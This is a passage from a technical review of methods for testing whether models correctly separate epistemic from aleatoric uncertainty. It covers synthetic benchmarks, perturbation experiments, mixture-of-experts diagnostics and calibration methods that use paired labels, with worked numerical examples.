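Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods and scored them by the rank correlation between their estimates and the true values. Average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, defined as posterior variance plus deployment gap, and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the noise. VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the average outcome and another to the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP-Het is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its final layer and a constraint on the earlier layers that helps keep dissimilar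 inputs apart. The worst methods were a network trained to predict its own errors and an evidential network, which outputs a distribution over possible means and variances.

The best and worst methods were the same under all three priors, so the result does not depend entirely on matching the method to the function. Matching still helped, since tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when the true function came from the tree prior and 12.8 otherwise.

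Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the posterior variance more closely than it did the full epistemic uncertainty. Even the better estimates therefore mostly leave out a part of the error that more data or a better model could reduce. This is unsurprising, because a model that could calculate its deployment gap, including the sign, could correct its forecast and remove the gap.

Since rank correlation ignores size, a method could also score well with epistemic variances that are all ten times too small.

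### How much the two estimates should correlate

The benchmark shows that some correlation between the two estimates is correct, although researchers, including Kirchhof and colleagues, often take a high correlation as a sign that a method has failed to separate them. Noisy outcomes constrain the function less, so epistemic uncertainty tends to be greater where there is more noise. The average rank correlation between the true noise and the posterior variance was 0.42.

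Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the difference excess entanglement. It depends on which definition of epistemic uncertainty supplies the true value:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over truth (posterior variance) | Excess over truth (posterior variance plus gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
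| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The result in the last row occurs because evidential methods calculate the epistemic estimate by dividing the aleatoric one by another output, $\nu$. If $\nu$ hardly varies, both estimates rank the inputs in the same order.

A low correlation does not show that the uncertainty estimates are accurate either, and the methods with little excess entanglement were not always the closest to the truth. This weakens an argument in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, which found a rank correlation of 0.28 between expert disagreement and per-expert variance in its model of drug binding and took this as consistent with partial separation. We don't know the true correlation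 for those molecules, so we cannot tell whether 0.28 is too high, too low or about right.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs was another unreliable substitute for the known answer. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. When all the wines were included, the methods ranked in close to the same order as on the benchmark. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The reference variance was still 1.36 times as high for the red wines, but the estimates from VLGP and SNGP-Het barely reflected the difference. Ensembles were best at detecting the red wines, although they tracked the reference variance among the white wines much less closely.

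None of the 17 methods was a mixture of experts or a mixture density network. The closest were ensembles of ten networks, which use the same variance formula but have equal weights and no gate. Wizgall and colleagues note that the variance of ten draws is noisy enough to limit the rank correlation to about 0.7, even if the draws come from the right distribution. The limit would be lower for a mixture of three experts. The benchmark's noise was also always Gaussian, so outcomes never formed two clusters, which is when a mixture's disagreement is most likely to be mislabelled.

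### Training on the answer

Bergna and colleagues use a simulator's answers to train a model rather than to evaluate it. They start from a prior-fitted network, which learns to forecast by training on many small synthetic data sets. The network takes a whole data set and one new case as input, and outputs a distribution for the new case's outcome. After training, it can forecast for a real data set without further fitting.

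Their version has two outputs. One is a distribution over the noise-free value $f$, divided into 999 bins, and the other is a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Spreading the first distribution out by the noise gives the forecast for the observed outcome $y$. For every synthetic case the simulator supplies $y$, $f$ and the true noise variance $\sigma^2$, and apart from a constant the loss is

$$-\log p(y)-\lambda_f\log q(f)+\lambda_\sigma\big(\log\hat\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2\big)^2,$$

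where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the bins containing $y$ and $f$, and the two $\lambda$s set the relative importance of the terms.

Many simulated functions could have produced the same small data set, so the best prediction of $f$ is its distribution across all of them, which is the posterior under the simulator's prior. Log loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly that distribution. Bengs and colleagues' negative results do not apply because the training labels, unlike ordinary ones, include the true value of $f$.

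The noise output is biased slightly low because squared error on the logarithm leads to the geometric mean, while the variance formula calls for the average. If the noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the model should output 2, but the average is 2.5. Bergna and colleagues describe the combined forecast as an approximation for this reason.

They tested the split by using it to decide what to try next. In one set of experiments, the models had 100 noisy trials to find good settings for a learning algorithm. They compared each model with a twin that had the same starting network and synthetic data but learned only to predict $y$, so it had to choose trials by total variance. With one starting network, the model with the split did better than its twin on five of the eight problems and had an average rank of 2.50 among eight methods, against 3.62 for the twin. With the other, it did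 better on only four of the eight. When the task was to choose which cases to label in five real data sets, the split gave a lower error in seven of ten comparisons, but mostly by about 1% or less.

These gains are modest, and they do not show that the estimated split is correct for the real data sets. The model learned the split from simulated data, so it could divide variance wrongly on real data if the noise has a different shape or the functions are rougher than in the simulations. Bergna and colleagues leave to future work the question of when the simulator's noise assumptions transfer to real tasks.

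### A four-cell test for mixtures of experts

A simulation designed for mixtures would vary the number of outcome clusters and the amount of data separately. Choi and colleagues tested three of the four combinations, omitting two clusters with missing data, but had no reference posterior. Wizgall and colleagues had a reference posterior but no mixtures or clusters.

The electricity example can supply all four. The prior is that the average load follows a random walk as temperature rises, where the change between two temperatures has a variance of 1 GW² per degree. The true noise variance around this average is 1.01 GW² in both the one-cluster and two-cluster versions. In the one-cluster version, the noise is Gaussian. In the two-cluster version, the factory with the unknown schedule adds or subtracts 1 GW with equal probability, and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.01 GW².

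The dense training set has 10,000 cases per degree from 20°C to 45°C, and the sparse one leaves out everything between 30°C and 38°C. The test input is 34°C. With dense data, the posterior variance of the average load there is about 0.005 GW² or less. With sparse data, the average load is known almost exactly at 30°C and 38°C, each four degrees from the test input, and its posterior variance at 34°C is 4 × 4/8 = 2 GW².

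| Outcomes | Data near 34°C | Correct aleatoric variance | Correct posterior variance | Likely wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | Dense | 1.01 | About 0 | Experts trained for different temperatures still disagree |
| One cluster | Sparse | 1.01 | 2 | The experts agree, or their variances rise instead |
| Two clusters | Dense | 1.01 | About 0 | Each expert takes a cluster, and disagreement is 1 |
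| Two clusters | Sparse | 1.01 | 2 | The experts extend the clusters across the gap, and disagreement stays at 1 |

The aleatoric estimate should therefore be the same in all four cells, and the epistemic estimate should depend on the data and not on the number of clusters. The last cell shows why all four are necessary. On its own, its disagreement of 1 looks like a reasonable, if low, response to missing data. Only a comparison with the dense cell shows that the disagreement is also present without the gap, and so is not caused by it.

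Posterior risk also includes the squared distance between the mixture's forecast and the reference posterior's mean. At 34°C, that mean is close to halfway between the average loads at 30°C and 38°C. If the forecast is 3 GW away from the mean, the correct epistemic uncertainty in the sparse cells rises from 2 to 11 GW².

MoGU would be a natural model to test first, since Aviv and colleagues interpret its two terms in exactly this way. Its weighted-sum loss gives every expert the same target, so it should pass the dense cells, whereas a mixture trained with the mixture likelihood should fail when there are two dense clusters. The sparse cells are harder to predict because no training outcome constrains MoGU's experts, or the variances its weights depend on, in the gap. For an ensemble of whole mixtures, the sum of the within-expert and between-expert terms should be 1.01 in every cell, and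 the variance between mixtures should go from about 0 to 2.

A model could do well on a single simulated function by chance, so the test should average over many functions and training runs. It should also include a deep ensemble without a gate, to separate faults of the mixture from faults of neural networks in general. It should use more than one prior because neural networks tend to produce smoother functions than a random walk, so a disagreement of 0.5 GW² in the gap might reflect a different but sensible prior. A different prior is a less plausible explanation if disagreement does not rise at all in the gap.

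Failing this test would be more informative than passing it. If a mixture assigns high epistemic uncertainty when data are plentiful and the only unknown is a factory's schedule, there is little reason to trust how it classifies uncertainty on a real grid, where similar hidden causes are common. Passing shows only that the mixture can separate the two kinds of uncertainty for noise and functions that a researcher chose. On a real grid, nobody knows the noise distribution or the right prior, and outcomes may form clusters of unequal size that shift with the weather.

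In Chen and Yu's simulation, ten times as much data moved the ensemble's noise estimate by only 4%, towards the true value. On records from a real wind turbine, with the inputs unchanged, ten times as much data more than doubled the estimate. The true value for the turbine is unknown, so we cannot tell from the two turbine estimates alone which is closer to it.

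## Perturbation tests: adding noise, removing data and shifting inputs

The true noise in the wind turbine's output cannot depend on how many of its records a forecaster trained on, so the small-sample and large-sample estimates cannot both be right. Perturbation tests extend this reasoning: a researcher changes the data in a way that should affect one kind of uncertainty much more than the other, then checks whether the model's estimates change as expected. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* likewise concludes that any validation of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty has to be indirect.

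### What each intervention should change

| Intervention | True aleatoric uncertainty | True epistemic uncertainty | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the training labels | Rises by a known amount | Stays level or rises, depending on the measure | Noisy labels carry less information |
| Remove training cases at random | Stays the same | Rises | The training schedule may suit one size better than another |
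| Withhold a region or a class | Stays the same for a region, undefined for a class | Rises there | The network may treat the withheld inputs as familiar ones |
| Corrupt the test inputs | Often rises | Usually rises | Corruption destroys information |

Label noise is the cleanest of the four because it leaves the inputs unchanged. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) randomly swaps labels within three pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The other four classes can serve as a control because their labels stay as reliable as before. The researcher also knows how much noise was added. For example, if labels drawn uniformly from all ten classes replace half of the originals, an image whose label was certain keeps it with probability 0.55 and gets each of the other nine with probability 0.05. The entropy of its label should rise from 0 to 1.68 nats.

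Label noise can also affect epistemic uncertainty. The average of $n$ outcomes with noise variance $\tau^2$ has an error variance of $\tau^2/n$, so doubling the noise variance doubles the epistemic variance. With class labels, the effect depends on the measure. Suppose 90 of 100 labels for some kind of input are "yes". The variance of the estimated probability is about 0.9 × 0.1/100 = 0.0009. If noise reduces the share of "yes" labels, $p$, to 70%, the variance rises to 0.0021. But mutual information is roughly this variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, which comes to $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 nats, in both cases. A correct variance measure should therefore more than double here, while mutual information should barely change.

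Corrupted inputs are harder to interpret. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, classifies noise in the input features as aleatoric, and a blurred photograph contains less information about its subject. A model may also have learned from its ordinary training data that blurry images are ambiguous. When a class is withheld from training, none of the model's labels is correct for inputs from that class, so there is no true aleatoric value to compare the estimate with.

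### JANUS: one term per test

*JANUS* (Racicot, 2026) tests a model of the same name, which generates synthetic tables and is not a mixture of experts. The model represents each column with a decision tree whose leaves hold counts of past outcomes, and calculates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from those counts. When the training data grew from 40% to 100% of a wine data set, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.167 to 0.089. When Racicot added 50% label noise in one region of a data set on iris flowers, the aleatoric estimate there rose from 0.348 to 1.009.

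Both changes are in the right direction, but the reported results cover only the term that was expected to change, not the one that should have stayed the same. Total uncertainty should also fall with more data and rise with more noise, so a model that reported its total as both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could pass.

Checking the epistemic term in the noisy region would have revealed little. The data contain three species of iris, so total entropy cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The aleatoric term is already 1.009 nats, which leaves at most 0.09 for the epistemic term, regardless of what the model has learned.

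The fall in the epistemic estimate also follows largely from its formula. In a leaf with many cases, the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases, so 2.5 times as many cases in the same leaves would reduce it by about 60%. The actual fall was 47%, perhaps because a larger training set also lets the tree split into more leaves. The result confirms that the formula works as designed, but not that it measures ignorance.

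Racicot interprets label noise differently in another experiment. Half the labels in a region are again noisy, but here JANUS succeeds if its *epistemic* estimate is high relative to its aleatoric one, and Racicot counts the ratio of 1.17 as a success. Random label noise cannot be evidence for both interpretations, and by the usual definition it is aleatoric.

### Checking that the other term stays still

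De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, test both terms under both interventions. They train on between 1% and 100% of the data, and separately shuffle between 0% and 100% of the labels. In each experiment, the loss of accuracy stands in for the uncertainty that they changed. This gives four correlations, which they combine into a disentanglement error:

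$$\tfrac14\Big(|r_{a,\text{noise}}-1|+|r_{e,\text{data}}-1|+|r_{a,\text{data}}|+|r_{e,\text{noise}}|\Big).$$

Here $r_{a,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the loss of accuracy in the label-noise experiment, and the other correlations are named the same way. The first two should be 1 and the last two 0. The table gives their results for deep ensembles trained from scratch, ignoring signs. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

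| | CIFAR-10, entropy split | ImageNet, entropy split | ImageNet, variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate and label noise (ideal 1) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Epistemic estimate and lack of data (ideal 1) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Aleatoric estimate and lack of data (ideal 0) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Epistemic estimate and label noise (ideal 0) | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Disentanglement error | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

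The third row shows that the aleatoric estimate depended strongly on the amount of data in every case. All three splits would appear to work if judged by the first two rows alone.

On CIFAR-10, estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose as the training set grew, whereas in most of Wimmer and colleagues' experiments it fell. The training schedule may be part of the reason. De Jong and colleagues gave smaller training sets proportionally more passes, which may have made the networks overconfident. When they kept the number of passes constant on a toy problem, networks trained on few examples underfitted and predicted more aleatoric uncertainty. So whether the estimate wrongly rises or falls as data is added can depend on how long the model trains.

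They treat the 0.64 in the fourth row as leakage and prefer the entropy split. Some of that correlation may be correct, though, because the variance of an estimated probability should rise with label noise. The 0.02 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from one run with four noise levels, and a measure that first rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero. On CIFAR-10, mutual information did fall when all the labels were random.

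Pre-training changed the results considerably. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights. The networks disagreed very little, both correlations that should be zero were above 0.9, and the error rose to 0.55. Experts that start as copies of one pre-trained model may well behave the same way as these networks, in which case a good result for experts trained from scratch would not carry over to them.

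### Correlated estimates and later tests

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the best-known evidence against the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It covers 19 reimplemented methods, 12 of which output a distribution over class probabilities, so their entropy can be split into epistemic and aleatoric estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for 11 of them.

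Mucsányi and colleagues recognised that some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet and therefore also less well learned. They estimated this inevitable correlation at 0.45 or less. The figure comes from comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' own epistemic estimates, so errors in those estimates could bias it either way. De Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test, because it cannot distinguish correct estimates, which may well be correlated, as in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, from those of a useless model that outputs its total uncertainty as both estimates.

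The objection is sound, but the two results are compatible. Mucsányi and colleagues compare images within one data set, while de Jong and colleagues compare averages across altered data sets. An ensemble's average disagreement could respond correctly to the amount of data even if disagreement and entropy rank individual images almost identically. An operator who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is uncertain needs the split to work for individual inputs, which de Jong and colleagues say their test does not guarantee.

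Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Not Just How Much, But Where* adds label noise at rates of 10% to 50% and divides the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. It treats a ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination. That threshold may be reasonable for mutual information, but it does not transfer to the variance formula. When a model estimates an average, doubling the noise variance doubles both the epistemic and the aleatoric variance, so even a perfect learner would have a ratio of 1.

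*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) tests models that infer a rule from examples in their input. Corrupting the results in some of these examples raised the estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The paper describes this as slightly surprising and concludes that earlier findings on separating the two uncertainties may not apply to such models. Some rise in both is to be expected, since wrong examples make outcomes noisier and the rule harder to identify. A bigger problem is that the size of the epistemic rise depended on how the posterior was approximated.

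### When disagreement shrinks for the wrong reason

Removing training data sometimes reduces disagreement, when it should increase it. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Disagreement rose as the subsets grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as they grew further. In simpler networks, disagreement was also low when the model was large and the data were scarce, which is where Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to be highest.

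In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) proposed two principles: epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data and rise with a larger model. They then counted how often the average mutual information fell when they added data or used a smaller model.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data, deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
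| More data, conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Smaller model, deep ensemble | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Smaller model, conflictual ensemble | 96% | 98% | 100% |

Their remedy, the conflictual ensemble, trains each of ten networks with a slight bias towards a different class, equivalent to adding one fake example of that class for every 20 real ones. This restores both trends, but the number of fake examples grows in proportion to the real data, so the disagreement never disappears. For an image whose label is certain, the loss is lowest when the nine networks biased towards other classes each assign 4.8% probability to their favoured class. Mutual information then stays at about 0.1 nats even with unlimited data.

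Fellaji and colleagues also prove that, with an exact posterior, mutual information cannot rise on average as independent data arrive. They therefore blame the ensemble's approximation of the posterior rather than the measure. Undertraining may also have contributed to the hole in Fellaji and Pennerath's earlier paper. They trained their simpler networks for the same number of passes at every dataset size, so networks with little data had far fewer updates and may have stayed close to their starting predictions, which were uninformative and similar across networks. De Jong and colleagues gave small datasets more passes and found that ensemble disagreement fell consistently as the data grew.

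The second principle is less secure than the first. It holds in Fellaji and colleagues' linear regression example because each added parameter adds prior uncertainty. If the prior on each parameter narrows enough as parameters are added, a larger model's predictions need not be more uncertain before training.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch suggests that the collapse in large models may happen because a wide layer averages over many internal sub-models. An ensemble of wide networks would then lose its disagreement in the same way as an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch took one very wide network trained on MNIST and searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified well. These ten sub-models recovered most of the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble. However, the search favored subsets that differed from one another, so it may have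 created some of that disagreement. Kirsch also says that other mechanisms could explain the collapse.

The results suggest caution when comparing disagreement between mixtures of different sizes. If wider experts disagree less, it may be because they learned more or because their width averaged out their differences.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a proxy

Many papers skip retraining and test whether epistemic uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data. The corruption and language tests on mixtures described earlier were of this kind. Such a test takes little compute and is useful for catching unfamiliar inputs. But epistemic uncertainty concerns the answer, not how unfamiliar the input is. A day at 38°C may be hotter than any on record, yet if every air conditioner is already running at full power at 35°C, there may be little left to learn about the electricity load at 38°C. The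 load on a familiar kind of day can also be poorly understood if the few examples are very noisy.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty-based detectors use uncertainty as if it were the same as unfamiliarity, and that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not fix this. The experiments mostly support their argument. De Jong and colleagues left one class at a time out of training and tested how well the aleatoric and epistemic estimates each detected it. They expected the aleatoric estimate to score 0.5, the chance level. With deep ensembles, it averaged 0.743 across four data sets, while the epistemic estimate averaged 0.741. They suggest that the networks' internal layers map unfamiliar inputs onto the same representations as familiar ones.

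Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, mixed CIFAR-10 test images with 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but an ensemble of five networks did not systematically disagree more about them than about the CIFAR-10 images. When they discarded the most uncertain images first, accuracy on the remaining images was higher using the aleatoric estimate than the epistemic one.

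Good results on a perturbation test can also be misleading. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the best detector of corrupted images measured distance from the training data and had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

Aldomà and colleagues propose modelling the probability of the input itself as a third source of uncertainty. This is difficult for images, where generative models sometimes give unfamiliar pictures a higher probability than familiar ones. It is much easier for a load forecaster, who can check whether tomorrow's temperature is above the highest in the training record.

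### Direction without size

Showing that each uncertainty term moves in the right direction doesn't test its size, and rank correlation had the same limit in the synthetic benchmark. In Kirsch's MNIST ensembles, for example, disagreement shrank on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks became wider, yet detection of the unfamiliar images improved slightly.

Added label noise is a partial exception because its amount is known. If a researcher adds noise with a variance of 3 GW² to the recorded loads, the within-expert term should rise by 3 GW². The test still checks only the increase, so a model whose estimate goes from 5 to 8 GW² passes even if the original noise variance was 1 GW². The epistemic term has no equally simple check, because the right increase after removing data depends on the prior.

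### Holding the gate fixed

In a mixture, either term can move because the experts changed or because the gate reweighted them. Retraining the two separately distinguishes these causes:

1. Train the mixture on the original data and record its gate weights for every input.
2. Change the data, restart the experts from new random parameters, and train them with the recorded weights held fixed.
3. Freeze the new experts and retrain only the gate on the changed data.

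Any change at step 2 comes from the experts, and any further change at step 3 comes from the weights. The experts have to restart because otherwise they would retain what they had learned from the removed cases. (The recorded weights still contain some of that information, so it is worth retraining the whole mixture as well.)

MoGU has no separate gate, so step 3 recomputes the weights from the new variances. This matters in the earlier example, where the two experts have means of 10 and 14 and variances of 4 and 1. Suppose the added noise has a variance of 3 and raises each expert's variance by exactly 3, while the means stay the same.

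| | Original data | Noise added, weights fixed | Noise added, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| Within experts | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Between experts | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

With fixed weights, the within-expert term rises by 3, as it should, and disagreement does not change. With recomputed weights, disagreement rises by 45%, because adding the same noise to both variances makes them more alike and the weights more even. Someone running an ordinary label-noise test would read this rise as greater epistemic uncertainty, although the experts' forecasts are the same.

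The gate can also hide a correct response from the experts. Suppose two experts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are 4 GW apart in hot weather, which gives a between-expert term of 1.4 GW². After most hot days are removed from the training data, they are 8 GW apart. If the weights stay fixed, the term rises to 5.8 GW². If the retrained gate moves to 0.99 and 0.01, the term falls to 0.6 GW², so epistemic uncertainty about hot weather appears to fall even though most of the data on it is gone. In classification, mutual information cannot exceed gate entropy, which is only 0.06 nats for the 0.99 and 0.01 weights.

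Removing data can also show when disagreement on real records has been mislabelled as epistemic uncertainty. If the experts disagree just as much when trained on half the data, as they would in the factory example, more of the same data is unlikely to reduce the disagreement. A fall in disagreement as data is added is weaker evidence that the uncertainty is epistemic, because a penalty or a longer training run can also make the experts more alike.

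All these comparisons need several training runs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* says the aleatoric estimate should be the same, up to numerical error, when a model is retrained on the same data from different starting weights. Mixtures will rarely meet that standard, but the variation between such runs provides a baseline. If disagreement on unchanged data varies by 30% from run to run, a 20% rise after removing half the data is not evidence that the removal had an effect.

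## Repeated labels as a partial substitute for the true split

Simulations and perturbation tests can expose a faulty split, but neither measures the noise already in a real data set. Two independent labels for the same input contain information about that noise, so they can be used to check a split on real data.

### What a second label adds

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it predicts 50% for a large group of scans. Perhaps every scan in the group is ambiguous, and a randomly chosen doctor would say "yes" half the time. Or perhaps half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, both groups have 50% "yes" labels. With two, they look very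 different:

| | Both "yes" | One of each | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan is ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half clearly "yes", half clearly "no" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In general, let $p$ be the true probability of a "yes" for a scan. Two independent labels are both "yes" with probability $p^2$, so across the group this happens with frequency $\mathbb E[p^2]$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(p)=P(\text{both yes})-P(\text{yes})^2 .$$

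This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the first group and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the second. If $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the group, the total variance of a label then splits as

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

as *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) sets out. This is the law of total variance again, with scans in place of experts. But here both terms describe the scans themselves, and anyone with enough pairs of labels can estimate them. The epistemic term is the spread of true probabilities among inputs that the model treats alike. If the model predicts $\bar p$ for all of them, this equals its average excess error, which single labels do not reveal.

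The same idea works for numerical outcomes. Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes averages to the noise variance, and their covariance across a group is the variance of the true averages. If we could run each day of the factory example twice, half the squared difference would average 1.01 GW² and the covariance would be zero, so we would correctly classify the two clusters as aleatoric. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to regression in this way.

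### Predicting one label from the other

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two labels for the same input, and let it "cheat" by using the first label to predict the second. The labels are independent given the input, so the first can't improve the prediction of the second if the model already predicts the true probabilities. Any improvement means the model was missing something about the input.

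A new input has no label to look at, so the model uses one of its own possible answers, $y$. It computes the probability of $y$, then the probability that a second label would also be $y$ if the first were. The epistemic variance is

$$V(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big[p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\big].$$

For the ambiguous scans, a first "yes" leaves the probability of a second at 0.5, so $V=0$. In the other group, it raises the probability to 1, so $V=0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. They call this property second-order calibration. Bengs and colleagues' negative results do not rule it out, because those results apply to losses that use one label at a time.

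The theorem also gives confidence intervals. If $V$ is 0.002 for some group of inputs, the true probability is within $\sqrt{0.002/0.05}=0.2$ of the prediction for at least 95% of them. The interval is wide because it must hold for any distribution of the true probabilities, and it doesn't identify which inputs are the exceptions.

Pairs can also be used to check a model that was trained in the ordinary way. If the forecast is $\hat y$ and the true average is $f$, then

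$$\mathbb E\big[(y_1-\hat y)(y_2-\hat y)\big]=(f-\hat y)^2,$$

because the noise in the two outcomes is independent and cancels on average. Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct the variance estimates of imperfectly calibrated classifiers. One could apply it to a mixture of experts by selecting the inputs where the between-expert term is about 4, say, and averaging the product over them. An average near 4 would support the epistemic interpretation, while an average near zero would mean that the experts disagree about something other than the true average.

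Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 annotators for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They aimed to predict what share of annotators would choose each class. In a harder version, they added classes to make the labels more random and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the average epistemic variance that each method predicted with the actual squared gap. SNGP is closely related to the SNGP-Het network in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark.

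| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its disagreement did not change. The paired labels seem to have made the difference, since SNGP underestimated its error tenfold without them and estimated it almost exactly with them. The other methods were trained on the same two labels per image, but as separate examples.

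These test images came from the same collection as the training images. The guarantee holds on average over inputs like the training data, so it would not cover an unfamiliar input such as a load forecaster's first severe heatwave.

The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, where many different statements about a digit can be correct. They accepted or rejected each statement based on the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid y,x)$. If the model is calibrated and only statements with a ratio of at least 0.95 are accepted, at most 5% of the accepted statements are false. The bound mostly held, but the ratio, which should never exceed 1, was 10,000 or more for a few malformed statements.

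### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to $k$ labels per input. Their model predicts a distribution over possible label probabilities, as a mixture of experts does for classification. The model is higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the distribution of true label probabilities over the inputs that receive the same prediction. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs. Their only assumption about how the data arise is that the labels for each input are independent.

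The average can still be wrong for every input. Suppose half of the scans with a 50% prediction are ambiguous, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the rest are clear, with an entropy of zero. The estimate from a perfectly calibrated model is 0.347 nats for all of them. To do better, the model would have to distinguish the ambiguous scans from the clear ones.

Two labels per input determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, which is enough for the variance formula, but entropy can require more labels. For example, $p$ might be 0.25 for half the scans in one group and 0.75 for the other half, while in a second group $p$ is 0.5 for three quarters of the scans, 0 for an eighth and 1 for an eighth. Both labels are "yes" 31.25% of the time in each group, but the average entropies are 0.562 and 0.520 nats. A third label would not help, because both groups are symmetric around 0.5.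 Four labels would distinguish the groups, because all four are "yes" 16.0% of the time in the first and 17.2% in the second.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses tasks with known probabilities to measure what two labels per input miss. In a credit-risk task, the predicted distribution of label pairs was off by only 0.017, but it was off by 0.144 when used to estimate the distribution of true probabilities. Nearly all of the larger error came from having only two labels. If every input has a probability of 0.5, the average of two labels is still 0 or 1 half the time, so treating these averages as probabilities creates a false spread.

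The theoretical label cost grows quickly. Ahdritz and colleagues give a number of inputs that is enough to learn the distribution of $k$ labels for one group, to within an error $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about:

- 1,000 inputs for two classes and two labels each
- 8,200 inputs for ten classes and two labels each
- 12.8 million inputs for ten classes and ten labels each.

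These are worst-case figures, and the method can work with far fewer. In their test on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used 5,000 images for calibration and sorted them into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, an average of 50 per group. The aleatoric estimates improved as they increased the number of labels per image from one to 50, with a clear gain beyond two. Part of that gain is arithmetic, because entropy computed from only two labels is too low on average. When $p=0.5$, the two labels agree half the time and then have zero entropy, so the average across pairs is half the true value.

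### Deciding when to ask a stronger model

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, use higher-order calibration to choose whether to accept a weaker model's prediction, consult a stronger model or a person, or abstain. They assume that the stronger source gives the true probabilities. Accepting the prediction incurs the irreducible loss plus the reducible loss, consulting incurs the irreducible loss plus a fee, and abstaining incurs a fixed penalty.

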